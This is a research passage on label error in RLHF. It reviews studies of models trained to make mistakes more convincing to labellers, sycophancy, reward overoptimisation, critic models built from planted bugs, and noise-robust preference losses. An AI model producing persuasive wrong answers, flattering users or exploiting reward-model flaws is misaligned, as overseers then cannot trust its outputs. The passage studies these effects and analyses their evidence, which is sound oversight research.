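The example also leaves out right answers. If labellers approve those more often than polished mistakes, and the policy can produce them, the same training makes right answers more common. In the reading experiment, the policy usually could not have known the right answer.

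### A passage cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reran the reading experiment because they wanted to build on it. Their trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found that the original code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

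They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. The full passage therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

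Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real labellers often lack time to check long texts. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper does not mention this choice. It also presents its setup as standard practice.

The new study did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, cutting off about a third of the prompts. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check.

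The original study is still good evidence that training on rewards based on poorly informed judgements can make a model's mistakes more convincing to people, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to produce convincing mistakes exists, and the sycophancy that followed from training on users' reactions is a related case. Stronger models can answer more questions correctly, but they can also argue better for wrong answers.

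### Planting bugs to train a critic

One remedy is to help the labeller. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's answers, mainly in code. To judge CriticGPT, they had to solve the same problem again, because people who cannot find a bug also cannot tell whether a critic has missed it.

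To solve this, the researchers had contractors plant bugs. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle mistake and described it as if reviewing someone else's code. To keep the bugs hard to find, the contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the mistake in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description, and could easily see which critiques had found the bug because they knew where it was. Training otherwise followed ordinary RLHF. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better.

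In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT's critique identified this flaw but overstated other problems in the same program.

### People with and without critiques

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes reviewing a program, yet they found far fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. Some did not know the code library involved, but they missed more bugs mainly because they made fewer comments.

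On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, readers preferred the results to unassisted human critiques 60% of the time. Contractors working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer faults, but they still invented more than people working without it.

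In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), longer critiques described more real bugs but also more imaginary ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would give the best labels. The paper acknowledges that contractors sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about an imaginary bug.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second labeller gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. Some of the difference may arise because the 24% figure counts only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some lower ratings may have been mistakes caused by the critique.

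In a test closer to ordinary labelling, CriticGPT-style critiques made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder. The researchers had generated many solutions to find ones that passed, but used only one critique per solution, so a more thorough critic might have helped.

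McAleese and colleagues also did not train a policy on assisted labels. They warn that critics could introduce systematic label error of their own.

### Evidence without a verdict

Later studies found that people often accept AI help without judging it well. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected a model's labels on tables of emissions data. They tended to leave some of the model's mistakes in place, and those with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate. Bonuses for the best performers did not improve accuracy, which is direct but limited evidence that paying labellers more does not improve labels.

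*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how much they agreed. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, but they rarely changed their own ratings, so noticing a mistake may not be enough to improve the label.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to help people without misleading them. They had people with access to a search engine check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and an AI checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people.

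The researchers then gave people different parts of the checker's work on these difficult sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdict were more accurate than unassisted raters when the verdict was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right, and did not measurably lower accuracy when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the researchers used the checker for confident cases and a majority vote of people with this evidence for the rest.

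In a later round, the evidence no longer helped raters from the same group, who had become more practised. Individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, and showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar division of work on reading, expert knowledge, fact-finding and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of online participants was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, so combining human and model answers raised accuracy to just 69.3%.

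Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The participants were not specialists, and most tasks asked them to answer questions rather than judge finished answers, so the results are weaker evidence of what a qualified labeller could catch.

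### Where judging stops being easier

Judging an answer usually takes less effort than producing one, but it is not always accurate. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), 195 people took less time to grade solutions than to solve problems, but their verdicts were close to chance when a solution left out necessary reasoning. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a likely reason. Evaluators often skimmed fluent answers, filled in gaps themselves and treated speculation as reasonable elaboration.

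The advantage of judging answers over producing them also depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, a model needs to produce only one, while a judge has to recognise any of them and reject the near misses. The same issue affects AI feedback. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged steps in very difficult mathematics more reliably than they produced them. Part of that gap may be luck, since a judge choosing between two verdicts can be right by guessing. The advantage may disappear when the task is recalling facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test in which a model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at giving them.

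Critiques of an answer can sometimes help people judge it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than a model at answering exam questions but did better when they judged its answers. On one set of mathematics questions, the model was right 46% of the time, people who assessed its answers 53%, and people who assessed critiques of those answers 56%. These are modest gains on exam questions, and CriticGPT's failure on contest programs suggests that critiques do not always make a hard judgement easier.

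Developers can also train the policy to write answers that people can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tried this on school mathematics and found a tension between getting the most answers right and writing solutions that are easy to judge. A developer who rewards only correctness may therefore get a more capable model whose work labellers find harder to check.

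## Experiments in which the right label is known

Researchers can measure how much a wrong label harms a model only if they know which labels are wrong, and with human judgements they rarely do. Many therefore treat a large reward model's labels as correct, train smaller models on them, and sometimes flip some on purpose. Simple arithmetic predicts much of what they find.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

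Suppose two labellers judge pairs that each have one right answer, each labeller is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Solving the formula for 0.73 gives a q of 0.84, so each researcher would have been right about 84% of the time. The error rate of 16% is lower than the disagreement rate of 27% because a mistake by either person alone causes a disagreement.

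Voting also helps when labellers make mistakes independently. If three labellers are each right 75% of the time, all three are right on 42% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. In the 2020 project, single labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time. The same arithmetic predicts about 78% for a majority of three, and OpenAI measured 77%, so most of these labellers' mistakes seem to have been independent.

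Voting makes labels less accurate when labellers share a habit that makes each of them wrong more often than right. If each is right only 45% of the time on some kind of pair, a majority of three is right 43% of the time and a majority of 101 about 16% of the time.

### Twenty per cent of labels wrong

Suppose 90% of careful labellers prefer answer A, and someone then flips 20% of the labels at random. The share for A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The score gap that a reward model learns shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still has the higher score. In general, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies every preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the order of the answers stays the same as long as ε is below one half.

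If the same number of errors all favour one answer, they can reverse the order of the two answers, as in the earlier example of workers who relied on a chatbot. The table below starts with a narrower preference, 60% for the better answer, and a policy that gives both answers equally often.

| Errors in the labels | Labels for the better answer | Score gap | Policy's use of the better answer, with β at 0.1 |
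|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |
| 20% flipped at random | 56% | +0.24 | 92% |
| 20% changed from the better answer to the worse | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

Collecting a million labels instead of a thousand would only make the reward model's estimate of the gap in each row more precise, including the reversed one.

Random errors still increase the number of labels needed to establish which of two answers is preferred. When the preference is close and a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 when 20% are flipped and 25 when 40% are.

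### Perfect labels and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, removed label error by replacing human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Whichever answer this model scored higher was by definition the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the large one to measure the true quality of the policy's answers.

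Every label was correct, but as optimisation went on, the true score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is reward overoptimisation, which Meta's character team later diagnosed in version 12 of its model.

The researchers fitted a formula to each of two ways of optimising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in true score is then

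best-of-N sampling: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b, the gain under best-of-N sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero when d is 5. Halving b would double both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

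Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. A larger policy started out better and so gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

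Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve true quality at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also considered why quality falls. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both the true score and the noise follow a normal distribution. Selecting high-scoring answers then selects partly for noise, but the true score still rises on average. If the noise varies as much as the true score, half of each extra point in the reward model's score is real improvement on average. This kind of noise slows improvement but doesn't make answers worse. To explain the fall, the researchers suggest that the policy reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example,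 if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The problem is then a lack of labels for the new answers, rather than errors in the existing labels.

The formula gives a reason for labelling in rounds, as Anthropic and Meta did. If a policy covers the same total distance in k rounds instead of one, with a new reward model for each round, the final gain is larger by b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test.

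The design has one large limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. The experiment defined quality as whatever the large reward model preferred, so it could not include labellers who choose something other than what they really want.

### How much more labels help

Later work extended the result to training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

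Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a simple rule for the effect of dataset size, which Gao and colleagues had not found. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label comparisons and trained reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then recorded the highest true score each trained model could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers.

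The peak rose in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. √log M is 2.63 for 1,000 comparisons, 3.03 for 10,000 and 3.39 for 100,000, so each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the peak a little less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, the data were consistent with both this rule and plain log M, but returns diminish steeply under either. The theory also implies that a developer with ten times as many comparisons can add only a fixed amount of KL divergence, about 2.3, before the risk of overoptimisation rises.

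Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that 33.6% of them contradicted the true scores. The same rule still fitted well, which suggests that more labels keep helping even when a third of them are wrong, provided that the errors are random and fall mostly on pairs with similar true scores, as these did. The errors could still have done harm, because a curve can keep its shape and lie lower.

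### A loss that allows for wrong labels

If a developer knew how often labels were flipped, training could undo the shrinkage. Let Δ be the score gap in favour of the answer that the label calls better, and ε the flip rate. Such a label can arise in two ways. Either the labeller preferred that answer and the label survived, or the labeller preferred the other one and the label was flipped. The probability of the label is therefore

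P(label) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε[1 − σ(Δ)]

As with the ordinary losses, the corrected loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log{(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε[1 − σ(Δ)]}

In the earlier example, 74% of the labels favoured A after 20% had been flipped. With ε at 0.2, the loss is lowest when 0.8σ + 0.2(1 − σ) equals 0.74. That gives a σ of 0.90 and a gap of 2.20, both the same as before the flips. The only change for DPO is that Δ is β times the difference between the two log ratios.

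Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the loss in this form. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived theirs by a different route:

loss = −log[(e^Δ + c)/(e^Δ + 1)], with c = ε/(1 − ε)

The two differ only by the constant log(1 − ε), so for a fixed flip rate they train a model identically.

The correction also changes how much each label counts. When the reward model scored the Rayleigh scattering answer 1.5 points higher, a mistaken click on the other answer moved the scores with a weight of 0.82. With ε at 0.2, the weight falls to 0.29. If the gap were 6 points, the click would have almost no effect. As with KTO, the drawback of this protection is that surprising labels have little effect even when they are correct.

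In practice nobody knows ε. Wang and colleagues treat c as a setting to adjust and prove that setting it too high does no harm, but their proof assumes that every pair has an answer that all labellers would choose if they made no mistakes. Where people really differ, too much correction treats their disagreement as error. If 60% of labellers honestly prefer one answer and the developer sets ε to 0.4, the loss treats the preference as unanimous.

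### Labels flipped at random

Wang and colleagues tested the corrected loss, UDPO, on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random and trained models with UDPO and other methods, including rDPO and Dr.DPO, which are earlier attempts to make DPO robust to noise. GPT-5 then compared each model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. These are the win rates for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

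| Method | Helpfulness, 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's scores by 5 to 8 points, and flipping 40% lowered them by about 16. UDPO's scores fell by at most 1 point at 20% and by 5 to 9 points at 40%. One score rose after flipping, so differences of about a point mean little.

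Both datasets contained errors before any labels were flipped, so even the 0% columns include some, though estimates of how many vary widely. Wang and colleagues attribute UDPO's lead in these columns to its correction of these errors. Part of the lead may have a simpler explanation, that DPO was overfitting the comparisons whether or not they were wrong. IPO, a variant of DPO that limits how far training pushes two answers apart, does not estimate the flip rate, yet it scored 86.5% on the unflipped summaries, against DPO's 72.2%.

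Label smoothing, an older remedy, did not help on average. It trains the model to be less sure of every label, which further shrinks the gaps that random flips have already reduced. If 74% of labels favor A and smoothing is set at 20%, the learned preference for A falls to 64%.

The researchers also trained ordinary reward models and used each one to pick the best of 20 answers. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, which random flips should preserve. For the Llama model, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate by only 2 to 3 points. But with 40% flipped, a smaller Qwen reward model trained on the helpfulness data won 43.9% of the time, so using it was worse than taking the policy's first answer. Random flips preserve the order only when there are enough labels, and the dataset may have been far too small for a flip rate of 40%.

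### Labels flipped by a pattern

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, because long answers, for instance, are tiring to compare. Xu and colleagues made the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers, and flipped the pairs with the highest chance. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a version of Anthropic's data in which the better answer is usually obvious. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the corrected loss with a separate flip rate for each pair, and a small model estimates these rates during training. "Accuracy" in the table is how often the trained policy ranks unflipped test pairs correctly.

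| Labels flipped | DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO accuracy | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 99.0% | 87.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

Flipping just 10% of the labels reduced DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%. The flips were concentrated in one kind of pair, for which nearly every label was wrong. DPO's accuracy stayed close to the share of labels left unflipped, as one would expect if the model had learned the reversed preference for those pairs. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows which pairs are mislabelled.

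This collapse is not directly comparable with the milder losses under random flips, because the models, datasets and judges differed. The test also favoured FA-DPO because the flips came from the same kind of formula that the method fits, although the researchers gave it only the length features. With human labellers, a developer would have to guess which features matter. If people choose differently when answers are long, the developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether they are making mistakes or have different preferences about long answers.

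On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy from 68% to 52%, little better than guessing, but its win rate only fell from 67% to 64%. A model can apparently still write good answers after losing most of its ability to rank them.

### Accurate reward models that teach poorly

Conversely, an accurate reward model can produce little improvement. If four answers score 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, the ranking may be perfect, but the leave-one-out method gives the best answer an advantage of only 0.02, so the policy barely learns.

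Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect through reward variance, which measures how much scores differ among the answers the policy tends to write. They proved that when variance is low, quality improves slowly however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time for a given improvement scales with the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. Multiplying every score by 100 would also raise the variance, so the researchers put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

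The main experiment again used a strong reward model to define true quality. Five other reward models were trained on its labels, each with a different share of the pairs written by the policy itself. A sixth, perfectly accurate model was built by compressing the differences between the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
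|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward model improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the early gain in true quality, while accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because one of the six had been built to be accurate but unhelpful.

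The result is about speed, and accuracy still matters. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall. One public reward model with high variance and low accuracy produced the largest rise in its own score, but the answers did not improve. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the early gain, with a correlation of 0.94. Best-of-N sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

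Razin and colleagues also found that different policies learned best from different reward models. The same labels could therefore be more useful to one developer than to another, which is a reason to collect labels on the current policy's own answers.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones. They stopped training reward models at various points, used them to train small T5 models to answer factual questions, and got the best results from reward models of moderate accuracy. They suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted, and that moderately accurate ones gave more varied scores on some tasks. But the results were judged by other reward models, which were right only about 70% to 78% of the time, hardly better than the best of the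 reward models being tested. The finding is weak evidence by itself, though Razin and colleagues' theory makes it less surprising.

A mistake on a near-tie also lowers accuracy as much as a mistake on an obvious pair. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, used labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. When every preference appeared equally often in training, their model ranked answers most accurately, about 8 points ahead of the nearest older method. When strong preferences appeared more often, it ranked answers less accurately but wrote better ones. They conclude that learning weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make a model's writing worse.

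### Students that outperform their teachers

The most direct evidence against a simple limit comes from models that outperform whatever labelled their data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, although it was trained only to match the weaker model's labels.

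Anthropic's largest reward model had also done slightly better than the labellers it learned from. If a teacher's mistakes are scattered, a student has no simple rule for reproducing them, and its pretraining may make the right pattern easier to learn. But the student can learn consistent mistakes, because they follow a rule.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses a simple statistical model to study when a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as data grows. If most of the teacher's error is variance, meaning random error that depends on which examples it happened to see, a student with suitable settings can always achieve this. If most of it is bias, meaning systematic error, the student can still do so in some cases. The student cannot do so if the teacher was already tuned as well as possible.

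A student may not need to be larger than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* considers a teacher and a student of the same type, and gives the student only a limited number of the teacher's labels. With so few labels, the student cannot copy the teacher exactly, so more labels from a flawed teacher could hurt. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly warns against training the strong model for too long, because it starts to fit the weak model's errors. It also finds that the weak model remains one of the main limits on the strong model, so better labels still help.

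*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to raise that limit by filtering. A small network uses the weak model's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, and the student trains only on those predicted to be correct. The student then teaches a stronger model, and the gains accumulate over several generations. As with Skywork's filtering of public preference data, success depends on whether the filter can recognise the teacher's consistent mistakes.

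### What formal bounds prove

Aouad and colleagues report that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that linear reward models approach the true reward as comparisons accumulate, if people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Under the same assumptions, a policy trained on the estimated reward can still fail, even if the labels are accurate. A pessimistic version, which marks down answers about which there is little data, succeeds if the comparisons cover the right kinds of answers.

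Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average gain in answer quality from M comparisons. They treat the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the labels give no information about the rest, so the average gain cannot exceed what the best of 2M draws would give. If all the answers are relevant to the prompt, the limit is √(2 log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations, or 4.45 for 10,000 comparisons and 4.94 for 100,000. Noise in the labels does not change this limit, but it does affect the gain that the researchers prove is achievable. The limit should not be applied directly to a real dataset, because real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, which independent draws do not allow.

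Other guarantees depend on conditions that are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues prove that if their loss comes within 0.005 of its lowest possible value, the reward model picks the wrong answer at most 10 percentage points more often than the best possible one. They do not establish how many labels are needed to come that close. Xu and colleagues prove that their policy will be right if the estimated flip rates are right, and that the estimated flip rates will converge quickly if the model already predicts people's preferences correctly. Neither of these two results shows that the model and the estimated flip rates will correct each other when both start out wrong.

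Many older bounds cannot be calculated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these bounds depend on the unknown complexity of the reward model, on the ideal parameters that training is meant to find, or on constants that never shrink as data grows. Their bound removes all three by approximating the reward model as linear around its learned parameters.

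A tighter bound describes more precisely how well a reward model matches the preferences behind its labels, but it cannot show that those preferences are right. If most labellers choose a convincing wrong answer over a clumsy correct one, and a proof of convergence assumes that their choices are correct, then the proof guarantees that the model will learn to prefer the wrong answer.
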